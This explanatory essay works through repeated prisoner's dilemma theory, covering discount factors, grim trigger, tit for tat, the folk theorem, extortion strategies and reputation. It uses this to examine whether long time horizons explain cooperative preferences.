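# The shadow of the future: do long time horizons explain cooperative preferences?

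## The argument and the ideas it uses

In game theory, the shadow of the future is how expected later dealings influence what an agent does now. A shopkeeper who will see the same customer next week has a reason to weigh goods honestly that a pedlar passing through town lacks. The idea is older than game theory. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a chapter of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume imagines two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help. But once the farmer whose corn ripens first has been helped, he gains nothing by returning the help the next day. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests.

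The farmers can do better because there will be other harvests. Each learns to help the other "without bearing him any real kindness", as Hume puts it, because he expects help in return. The other returns the help because he would lose all later help if he refused.

People who think far ahead and reflect on their values tend to endorse caring for others. One explanation is that, like the two farmers, they have learned that treating others decently benefits them in the long run. If that is the whole explanation, someone strong enough not to need anyone's help later would have no reason to keep treating others decently. But if people who think far ahead want others to do well for its own sake, being that strong should make less difference to how they act. Telling these cases apart requires a model of the temptation to cheat, a way of weighing later payoffs against present ones, and care with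 the phrase "long time horizon", which people use for several different things.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

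The same entry has a version about trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would like two caps best of all. Each decides whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Handing it over is the cooperative move and keeping it is defection. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gave the game the payoffs that have become standard:

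| Your move | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| You defect | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. So defection is better whatever the other player does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone.

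Two conditions define the game. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, and R must exceed the average of T and S. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

Axelrod also assumed that the players cannot make enforceable threats or promises, and that they know nothing about each other except the history of their own dealings. Neither can eliminate the other or walk away. The payoffs already include any concern each player has for the other's interests, so a player who still prefers 5 to 3 does so after taking that concern into account.

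### Weighing later payoffs

When the same two players meet repeatedly, one needs a way to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The standard device is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round it lies in the future. A point now counts as 1, a point next round as δ, a point in the round after that as δ². One point in every round, for ever, is therefore worth

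1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

The discount weights 1 + δ + δ² + … sum to 2 for a player with δ = 0.5 and to 100 for a player with δ = 0.99. Endless mutual cooperation, at 3 points a round, is therefore worth 6 points to the first player and 300 to the second. Endless mutual defection, at 1 point a round, is worth 2 and 100. The points available in each round are the same for both players, but the difference between endless cooperation and endless defection is 4 points for the first and 200 for the second.

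The quantity 1/(1 − δ) is also an average horizon. Vince Knight's textbook chapter *Repeated Games* illustrates this with two construction firms that bid for city contracts. Each firm can keep its prices high or undercut the other, with the payoffs in the table above. The city may offer a new contract each quarter. If the chance of another contract after each one is δ, the firms can expect 1/(1 − δ) contracts in all. That is an average of two contracts at δ = 0.5 and a hundred at δ = 0.99, which would take twenty-five years at one contract a quarter.

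Payoffs beyond the average horizon, 1/(1 − δ), still count. For δ = 0.99 that horizon is 100 rounds, and a player still gives a payoff 100 rounds away more than a third of the weight of a payoff now. Marcus Hutter, in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), pairs the average horizon with a second measure, the number of rounds after which only half of the total weight remains. This is about 69 rounds for δ = 0.99 and one round for δ = 0.5, where the present counts for as much as the whole future.

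Knight's firms may value a profit next year as much as the same profit this year. Their δ is only the chance that there will be more business. A δ below 1 can also represent a preference for having things sooner, and Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, finds both readings in early remarks by the mathematician John Nash. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Both players cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14, which Flood took as evidence against the theory of equilibrium. Nash replied that the hundred rounds were really one long game. He wrote that cooperation backed by a threat of permanent retaliation would be an equilibrium if the game had no fixed stopping point, or if it went on for ever "with interest on utility", meaning with discounting.

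The mechanism was therefore described some thirty years before it got its present name. The phrase comes from Axelrod, who wrote in 1984 that when two players might meet again, the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present". Later in the book he advised reformers to "enlarge the shadow of the future". His weight for the next move, *w*, combines the players' preference for early payoffs with the chance that they will not meet again. It is the discount factor, δ, multiplied by the probability of another meeting. A player who values next round's payoff at 0.99 of today's, but has only an even chance of reaching the next round, gives it a weight of 0.495. An impatient player with δ = 0.5 who was certain to reach the next round would give it almost the same weight.

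### Four kinds of long horizon

Combining patience and the chance of another meeting into one number simplifies the arithmetic, but it makes the effect of reflection on a person harder to study. Thinking hard about one's values might make one more patient, but it will not make a stranger more likely to return. People mean at least four things when they say that an agent has a long horizon, and an agent can have any one of them without the rest.

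A patient person has a discount factor close to 1, so later payoffs count almost as much as present ones. Suppose a woman with a month to live is changing trains in a town she will never see again. She would rather have a good dinner on Saturday than a mediocre one tonight, so she is patient about the time she has, and the choice takes no elaborate planning. But neither she nor the man at the station kiosk can expect to gain or lose from what the other does later.

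Continuation probability is the chance that the same players meet for another round. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied animals with a high continuation probability and very little patience. They put eight pairs of captive blue jays in adjoining compartments and let one bird of each pair choose freely between cooperating and defecting, for payoffs of 6, 4, 2 or 0 food pellets. The other bird had to follow a programme, which in one treatment was to always defect. In another it played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's previous choice. Each free bird faced the same partner for about a thousand choices in every treatment.

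Against a partner that always defected, cooperation fell towards zero. Against tit for tat, the outcome depended on when the birds could eat. When food arrived after every round, cooperation declined in five of the eight birds. When it collected in a transparent box that opened only after every fourth round, all eight were still cooperating at raised levels at the end. The chance of another round was the same in both cases, but the box reduced the temptation of the immediate pellet. That temptation can be very strong in animals. Earlier experiments suggested that the first second of delay may remove as much as half of a food reward's value. Eight birds is a small sample, and three of them kept cooperating without the box. Still, the result fits the two conditions that Axelrod states in a condensed version of the book. Another meeting must be likely enough, and the players must give it enough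 weight when they choose now.

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent works out the consequences of its actions, regardless of how much weight it then gives them. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* measured it with a phone puzzle in which players trace a path through a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. A player who heads for the nearest gem each time is planning at depth one. In some grids that strategy leads to a dead end, and solving them requires thinking up to eight gems ahead. Chess programs are a familiar extreme, examining far more future positions than expert humans are believed to, as *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes. But a program can search twenty moves deep in a game that will be over within the hour, against an opponent it will never face again. The depth of the search also doesn't determine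 how patient the program is. Its designers could make it place almost no value on a win twenty moves away, and it would still search that far.

Researchers distinguish planning depth from patience. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* compared chess players with other people and measured planning separately from choices between earlier and later rewards. Jehiel (2001), in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, modelled repeated games in which players discount later payoffs in the ordinary way but forecast only a few rounds ahead. In that model, shallow planning could sometimes bring about cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

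Lifespan is how long the agent will exist. A healthy twenty-year-old with sixty years to live may still spend every wage on the day it arrives, plan nothing, and move to a new town each month. Conversely, Axelrod describes First World War soldiers in the trenches who could not count on long lives but faced the same small enemy unit every morning. They refrained from shelling the enemy's ration carts as long as the enemy left theirs alone.

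A lifespan can also have an end that everyone can foresee, which makes it different from a constant chance of stopping. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, contrasts a game that must end by some date with a game that has the same small chance of ending after every round. The maximum time remaining shrinks towards zero in the first game, while the expected time remaining in the second stays the same however many rounds the players have completed.

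None of the four is concern for anyone else. The discount factor multiplies only a player's own payoffs, so a player can be patient without caring about others, or care about others without being patient. Suppose the points in the table are dollars, so that they do not already include any sympathy, and a player counts each dollar the other receives as worth *a* dollars of his own. If the other cooperates, cooperating gives this player 3 + 3*a* and defecting gives 5. If the other defects, cooperating gives 5*a* and defecting gives 1 + *a*. Once *a* is above two-thirds, cooperating is better in both cases, so the player would cooperate with a stranger in a single meeting even with a discount factor of zero. A player with δ = 0.99 and *a* = 0 would defect in that meeting, even though he gives next round's payoff almost the same weight as today's.

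### The argument in five premises

With these ideas in hand, the claim that long time horizons explain cooperative preferences can be broken into five premises:

1. Cooperation pays patient agents who expect to meet again.
2. Reflection makes agents more far-sighted.
3. So reflection recommends cooperation.
4. This is why the preferences people hold after reflection look pro-social.
5. The reason for cooperating is instrumental, so it lapses when others can no longer answer back.

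The claim that cooperation benefits patient agents who meet again (premise 1) is a case of the folk theorem, a mathematical result by which almost any outcome can be an equilibrium among patient enough players if it gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others can force on them. The theorem holds under stated conditions, and whether two actual neighbours or states satisfy them is an empirical question.

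Premise 2, that reflection makes agents more far-sighted, is an empirical claim about psychology, and "far-sighted" could mean more than one thing. Careful thought might make people more patient, as the mathematics behind premise 1 requires, or it might make them plan more steps ahead while caring about next year exactly as much as before.

The conclusion that reflection recommends cooperation (premise 3) draws on both and adds a philosophical step. The theorem is about what can be an equilibrium. To get from that to a recommendation about what an agent has most reason to do, the argument needs a view about what makes a choice rational, and about why an agent should pick the cooperative equilibrium when mutual defection is an equilibrium too.

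Premise 4 is also empirical, because it is a causal claim. It is true only if people's preferences become more pro-social when they reflect, and do so because cooperation is advantageous. But the same pattern could have other causes. Axelrod remarks that parents and schools put tremendous effort into teaching children to value the happiness of others, and a person who reflects may be endorsing what they were taught.

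Premise 5 is part philosophical, part arithmetical and part empirical. Whether the agent's reason for cooperating is only instrumental, a means to some other goal, is a philosophical question about what the agent values and why. If it is only instrumental, the consequences can be calculated. Against a partner that keeps cooperating because it has no way to respond, every round is like a single round, and defection earns 5 where cooperation earns 3. Axelrod's model excludes this case by assuming that neither player can eliminate the other or leave. Whether any agent could become powerful enough to make that assumption false is an empirical question.

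## How patience makes cooperation possible

Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once, then defecting forever. If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma use it, each gets 3 points a round as long as neither defects. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor.

A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth

R/(1 − δ).

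A player who defects now gets T in this round. The partner defects from the next round on, and the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect too. So the cheater gets P in every later round, and cheating is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

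δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The cheater gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.5 all the later rounds together weigh exactly as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss cancel. (A player who could expect more than 1 point a round after a breakdown would lose less, and would have to be more patient for the threat to work.)

The threat is also credible, because carrying it out is in each player's own interest. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect for ever, so cooperating would earn 0 rather than 1. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when no player would gain by departing from the plan after any history, including histories that would never occur if everyone kept to it.

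### Tit for tat needs more patience

Under grim trigger a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, which copies only the partner's previous move, gives a cheater a way back. This makes cheating cheaper. Someone facing tit for tat can defect, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then defect again once the partner has resumed cooperating. The payoffs run T, S, T, S and so on, which is worth

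T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + … = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), always cooperating is at least as good when R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

The table gives the total value of three ways of playing against a partner who uses tit for tat.

| Your play | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Always defect | 5.7 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
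| Alternate, defecting first | 6.0 | 7.8 | 26.3 |

At δ = 0.6, the threat of permanent defection is enough to keep both players cooperating, but the milder threat of tit for tat is not.

Tit for tat also has a credibility problem. Suppose Rose cheats Bill once and then goes back to tit for tat. If Bill retaliates, his payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, starting with 5. If he ignores the defection, both return to 3 points a round. At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 26.3 to him and ignoring the defection is worth 30. Whenever δ is above two-thirds, tit for tat would deter Rose, but Bill would do better not to retaliate if she did cheat. Rasmusen makes the same argument for players who do not discount at all, and concludes that tit for tat, unlike grim trigger, is not subgame perfect.

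### When cheating takes time to notice

Both thresholds assume that the partner sees a defection at once. Suppose instead that a cheater collects T for *k* rounds before the partner finds out and stops cooperating for good. Cheating is then worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ),

and it is no better than cooperating when δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5. For *k* = 1 this is the grim-trigger condition. If detection takes ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.93, and if it takes a hundred, at least 0.993.

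A player places a share δᵏ of their total weight on the rounds after the first *k*. Cheating is therefore unattractive if at least half of that total weight still lies ahead when the partner finds out. If δ = 0.99, the partner has about 69 rounds to discover the cheating, which is the player's horizon by Hutter's second measure.

Better monitoring can make up for a lack of patience. Two players with δ = 0.8 can sustain cooperation if detection takes three rounds, but not if it takes four. The length of a round also matters. Knight's construction firms bid once a quarter, so ten rounds take two and a half years. A quarterly δ of 0.93 means valuing a profit a year away at about three-quarters of the same profit now, which is impatient by the standards of most businesses. For partners who deal with each other once a year, ten rounds take a decade, so the same δ per round requires them to care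 about what happens ten years from now.

### A known last round

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both defect in round 20 because there is no later round in which to punish them. Both foresee this, so nothing they do in round 19 can affect round 20. They therefore defect in round 19 too, and the same reasoning carries back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. The result is the same however patient the players are, even with δ = 1 and a thousand rounds. Threats that nobody would want to carry out don't help either. Rasmusen shows that every equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to defection in every round, whether or not it is subgame perfect.

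People do cooperate in games with a known end, as Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did in most of their hundred rounds. Game theorists have found several conditions under which such cooperation is consistent with self-interest.

Players can cooperate even in a game with a fixed number of rounds if the single-round game has more than one equilibrium. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) includes this case in a general treatment of when repetition supports cooperation. Suppose either player can also call off the exchange, which costs both of them 2 points whatever the other does. If both call it off, neither gains by changing alone, so this is a second equilibrium alongside mutual defection. In a game of two rounds, the players can now cooperate in round 1 on the understanding that in round 2 they will both defect if both cooperated, and both call off the exchange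 if either cheated. A cheater gains 2 points in round 1 and loses 3 in round 2, so cooperation in the first round is an equilibrium when δ is at least two-thirds.

Doubt about the partner can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a general argument, and it is simple for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will follow grim trigger to the very end, whatever the incentives. Let N be the number of rounds left, counting the present one, and ignore discounting. A player who defects now gets at most 5, then 1 in each later round, or N + 4 in all. A player who follows grim trigger gets 3N if the partner is committed to it. Otherwise the worst that can happen is 0 now and 1 in each later round, or N − 1. Following grim trigger is then worth at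 least

0.01 × 3N + 0.99 × (N − 1),

which is more than N + 4 once N reaches 250. So a thousand-round game has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate for at least the first 750 rounds, although each is almost certain that the other is an ordinary self-interested player. If the chance of a committed partner is 10%, the players can cooperate until fewer than 25 rounds remain.

Benoît and Krishna conclude that whether a game is finite or infinite matters less than whether the players can still threaten each other near the end. They also describe an infinite game in which players who start out very patient always defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player loses 3. The discount factor starts close to 1 and gradually falls towards one-half. In one version, it is 0.995 in the first round and 0.68 by the hundredth.

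Cheating gains a player 3 points at once but loses 2 in each later round. When δ is close to one-half, all the later rounds together count only about as much as the present one, so the loss is worth about 2 points and cheating is worthwhile. Cooperation therefore fails in the distant rounds and, by backward induction, in the earlier ones too. If the lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5, cheating gains only 2, which the future losses just offset, and patient players can cooperate throughout. Players must therefore be patient today and also expect to stay patient enough, and likely enough to meet again, to resist later temptations.

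### The folk theorem

Cooperation under grim trigger is an instance of the folk theorem. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if the players can reach it by mixing outcomes from the payoff table. For example, if both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the other half, each averages about 2. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too.

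In the original theorem, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff can be the average payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the players discount the future little enough. In the proof, the players follow a plan that produces those payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. A cheater gains at most a fixed amount once but loses something in every later round, and the total loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

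In some games, however, punishing a cheater for ever also hurts the punishers, who would rather stop. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, solved this with a milder punishment. If the planned payoffs give every player more than some equilibrium of the single-round game does, the players can punish cheating by playing that equilibrium for ever. Nobody gains by departing from it alone, so the threat is credible and the result is subgame perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is mutual defection, which gives each player exactly the minimax payoff, so Friedman's proof covers all planned payoffs that give both players more than that.

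In other games the minimax payoff is lower than the payoff in any single-round equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the full result still holds for two players. For any feasible payoffs above the minimax payoffs, if δ is close enough to 1, a subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those payoffs on average. After a defection, both players hold each other to the minimax payoff for a set number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again. Both are willing to carry out the punishment because completing it returns them to the original plan.

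With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, which Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. Roughly, the players' interests must differ enough that some can be rewarded without rewarding the others. The players can then punish a cheater for long enough to wipe out the gain, and afterwards give a small bonus to those who took part in the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where the condition fails. Three players each choose one of two options, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options from each other, but they then get 0 as well. However patient the players are, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average payoff below one-quarter.

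All these versions assume that players observe each other's past actions. The players may also need a random signal that everyone can see, such as a public coin toss, to produce the payoffs exactly. Without one, they can still get as close as they like by taking turns.

### Cooperation is one equilibrium among many

The folk theorem applies to many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. If Bill always defects, Rose gets 1 in each round she defects and 0 in each round she cooperates, so she defects however patient she is. The same reasoning applies to Bill, so permanent defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor.

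Lopsided bargains can be equilibria too. Suppose Rose and Bill watch a random draw before each round. In 60% of rounds, the draw lets Rose defect while Bill cooperates, and in the rest both cooperate. If either player breaks this pattern, both defect in every later round. Rose averages 4.2 points a round and Bill 1.2, barely more than the 1 he would get if they stopped cooperating. Bill is most tempted to defect when both are supposed to cooperate, because he could then take 5 points instead of 3. He would gain 2 points once and lose an average of 0.2 in each later round. He keeps to the bargain if 0.2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which requires δ to be at least about 0.91.

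In bargains of this kind, patience makes Bill easier to exploit. At δ = 0.5 he won't accept less than equal treatment. At δ = 0.9 Rose can limit him to about 1.22 points a round, and at δ = 0.99 to about 1.02. The more he values the future, the smaller the advantage over permanent defection needed to keep him from cheating. An agreement to avoid waste wouldn't help him, because no feasible outcome is better for both of them than 4.2 for Rose and 1.2 for Bill.

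So patience doesn't guarantee that an agent will cooperate or treat its partners well. Rasmusen argues that showing a particular behaviour can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of an endless game means little, because almost any behaviour can. Games with a known end are no more informative once players have doubts about each other. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a theorist can produce the same range of outcomes in these games by varying what the committed type of player is committed to, however small the chance of meeting one. The premise that cooperation benefits patient agents who expect to meet again is therefore true only in a weak form. Patience makes it possible for them to sustain cooperation, but whether one of them benefits from cooperating still depends on what the other will do.

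### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found strategies that let one player, the extortioner, secure a lopsided share without any explicit bargain. In one of them, with the usual payoffs, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating the partner, and 0 after mutual defection. Over a long game, whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's. The partner's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives the partner about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73.

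Extortion of this kind works when only one side adapts. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this one-way learning: one player fixes a strategy and the other optimises against it. The two strategies are not in equilibrium, because an extortioner facing someone who always cooperates would do even better by always defecting. Extortion also does poorly against itself, because two extortioners eventually defect together and never cooperate again, so both get 1. This is a serious weakness in evolution, because a strategy meets itself more often as it spreads through a population. According to Fujimoto and Kaneko, evolutionary studies of the wider family of strategies that includes extortion found that cooperation or generosity spread and exploitation did not take over.

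But exploitation can last when both sides adapt. Fujimoto and Kaneko simulated two identical learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each learner chose its moves in response to the other's last one and gradually adjusted its strategy to raise its own long-run payoff, without discounting the future. From 10,000 different starting points, some pairs ended in mutual cooperation and some in mutual defection. Others settled into a stable relationship in which one learner did better than the other, although the exploited learner was also trying to raise its own payoff. Small differences at the start could change which outcome a pair reached. When the reward for mutual cooperation was raised from 3 to 4.5, exploitation disappeared, and only full cooperation and full defection remained.

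### Renegotiating after a defection

Grim trigger is subgame perfect because neither player gains by abandoning the punishment alone, but both would gain by abandoning it together. After Rose cheats, she and Bill face 1 point a round forever when they could have 3, so she can propose that they overlook the incident. If Bill would accept, she can expect this before she cheats, and the threat no longer deters her. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who believe cooperation is sustainable will not give it up just because one of them once cheated. They therefore propose a stricter test, under which an equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to follow one part of their plan when another part would be better for both.

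Grim trigger fails this test, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can pass it if the punishment benefits the victim. After Rose cheats, she must cooperate for one round while Bill defects, and then both go back to cooperating. Bill gets 5 during the punishment, so he doesn't want to cancel it. With the usual payoffs, cheating earns Rose 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, which is no better than steady cooperation once δ is at least two-thirds. She will also accept the punishment, because refusing only postpones it. She would gain 1 point now but delay her return to 3 points a round.

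Farrell and Maskin show that with punishments like this, sufficiently patient players can still reach every payoff that the folk theorem allows in the prisoner's dilemma. So renegotiation rules out grim trigger, but not cooperation or exploitation. In some other games, it limits how unequal a bargain can be. For example, when two firms compete on price, a collusive agreement survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least about 32% of the profits.

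Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, reach a similar conclusion about punishments even when groups can deviate together for only a single round and can't change what everyone expects afterwards. Under grim trigger, two players who are supposed to defect forever could both cooperate today and lose nothing later. Punishments that treat everyone alike typically fail for this reason, but punishments that divide the group can work.

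In their example, three women choose each month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella share, but Bella and Carol would each rather live with the other. If those two move in together, from the next month Ann shares with Carol and Bella is left alone. Bella would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2 for one month, then 1 in every later month, so she stays with Ann if the discount factor δ is at least one-half.

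### What selects among the equilibria

Patience does favour cooperation in one respect that the folk theorem leaves out. Suppose a player has to choose between grim trigger and permanent defection without knowing which the partner has chosen. Let *p* be the probability that the partner uses grim trigger. With the usual payoffs, choosing grim trigger is the better bet when

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 0.5, the player must be certain that the partner will cooperate. A 50% chance is enough at δ = 0.6, about 6% at δ = 0.9, and about 0.5% at δ = 0.99. A patient player risks a small loss in the first round for a long run of mutual cooperation, so even a suspicious one has reason to try. This links patience to cooperation more strongly than the folk theorem, which shows only that cooperation is possible, and laboratory experiments that vary the continuation probability provide direct evidence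 on the link. But the result assumes that players choose only between those two strategies, and the calculation changes if the partner might also be an extortioner or insist on a lopsided bargain.

A similar comparison of risks applies to learning programs that have no game theory built in. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that estimate from experience how much each move will earn in the long run. A program usually makes the move with the higher estimate and occasionally makes one at random. In one simulation, the programs played a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even in a single round. Cooperating earned 4 if the other player cooperated and 0 if not, while defecting earned 2 if the other cooperated and 1 if not. Against a partner equally likely to do either, cooperating therefore earns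 2 on average and defecting 1.5. When cooperating has the higher average against such a partner, the programs spend more of their time cooperating, provided random moves are rare.

Geng and colleagues also analysed a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other's by *b*. The learners remember only the previous round. Always defecting is stable at every discount factor δ, as in the folk theorem. When random moves are very rare, a form of grim trigger is stable if δ is above c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable if δ is above c/(b − c). A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if their moves differed, so two such players return to cooperation one round after they have both defected. Tit for tat is never stable, because a patient learner facing it does best by always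 cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting.

Random moves make grim trigger unstable when learners are very patient. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and one move in a hundred made at random, it is stable only for δ between about 0.20 and 0.985. In this version of grim trigger, learners resume cooperating if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A very patient learner stuck in mutual defection therefore does better to keep cooperating until the other cooperates by accident. Win-stay, lose-shift has no such upper limit on δ.

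In the simulation of this game, with δ = 0.999, learners whose initial estimates favoured defection moved on average to win-stay, lose-shift. Patience made that strategy stable, but defection was also stable, and Geng and colleagues attribute the learners' move away from defection to chance. Each learner revised its estimates from a batch of 64 interactions, and a small sample can make cooperating look better than it has been. In the game with two single-round equilibria, learners moved to cooperation faster with smaller batches and kept defecting with large ones.

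The simulation of the repeated dilemma used a single discount factor, so it does not measure how much more often patient learners escape than impatient ones. It also used a benefit five times the cost. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead, a player who cheats against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 points and loses 2 in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. Any discounting makes cheating worthwhile, so no amount of patience would make the strategy stable with these payoffs.

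## Reputation among people who may never meet again

Under grim trigger and tit for tat, the player who was cheated later punishes the cheat. Guests who stay for one night and never return can't punish a guesthouse owner this way, but they can write reviews that the next guests read before booking. The owner therefore has a reason to protect the guesthouse's reputation. An agent's reputation is what others believe about how it will behave, inferred from its past conduct. Game theorists first worked out how such beliefs sustain cooperation in a game where the same two players meet repeatedly and know which round is the last.

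### Imitating a reciprocator

In a finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, backward induction leads two self-interested players to defect in every round, provided each is certain that the other is self-interested. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) relaxes that certainty slightly. Suppose Rose is self-interested, but Bill thinks there is a 1% chance that she is a committed reciprocator, who plays tit for tat whatever the incentives. If she ever defects when tit for tat would cooperate, Bill learns that she is self-interested, and both defect from then on. She therefore has a reason to keep imitating a reciprocator.

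Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Bill puts the chance of a reciprocator at 1%. If he plays grim trigger, he has a 1% chance of earning 2 points more than mutual defection in every remaining round. His expected gain is therefore at least 0.02 points a round, minus a single point if Rose cheats him. While Rose plays tit for tat, her total stays within 5 points of his, so she gains almost as much as he does. After subtracting all such fixed losses, continuing to play tit for tat with *n* rounds left earns her at least 0.02(*n* − 2) − 8 points more than mutual defection. Stopping earns her at most 4 points more than mutual defection. She therefore plays tit for tat for as long as more than 602 rounds remain, or more than 62 if Bill puts the chance of a reciprocator at 10%.

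Bill may still defect now and then, but Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that doesn't depend on the game's length, so in a long enough game they cooperate nearly all the time. This limit applies to every equilibrium in which the players' plans and beliefs remain consistent as the game unfolds, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin's argument about a possible grim-trigger player showed only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

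Very little doubt is enough. Even if Bill knows that Rose is self-interested, she keeps up the imitation in the hope of fooling him, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. He acts as if she has fooled him, because that benefits him too.

Kreps and colleagues also tried a version in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys cooperating with someone who cooperates. Two self-interested players can then cooperate until near the end, each hoping to pass for someone with that preference. The result is weaker than the one for tit for tat, because equilibria with little cooperation also exist. And if only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout.

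### A patient seller and a line of customers

In *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) describes a firm that serves a new customer each round. The customer chooses between an expensive product, which is worth buying only if the firm has put effort into it, and a cheap one. The firm decides whether to make the effort before it knows what the customer will choose. The table lists the firm's payoff first.

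| | Customer trusts (buys the expensive product) | Customer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm honours the deal | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating earns the firm an extra point whatever the customer does. The customer does better by trusting if the chance of honest treatment is above one-half. If δ is at least 0.5 and everyone knows that the firm is self-interested, the firm's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1, where nobody trusts it, to 2, where everybody does.

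Suppose instead that customers start with a 1% belief that this seller always honours deals, and that each of them can see how the seller treated all the earlier ones. By Bayes' rule, an honest deal changes the belief to

new belief = old belief ÷ probability the customer gave to an honest deal.

A customer who doubts the seller thinks the chance of an honest deal is at most one-half. If the deal turns out to be honest, customers' belief that the seller is always honest at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six such deals raise it to at least 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. Once it is above 50%, customers think the next deal will probably be honest, so they buy. They can therefore doubt an honest seller at most six times, however long the seller stays in business.

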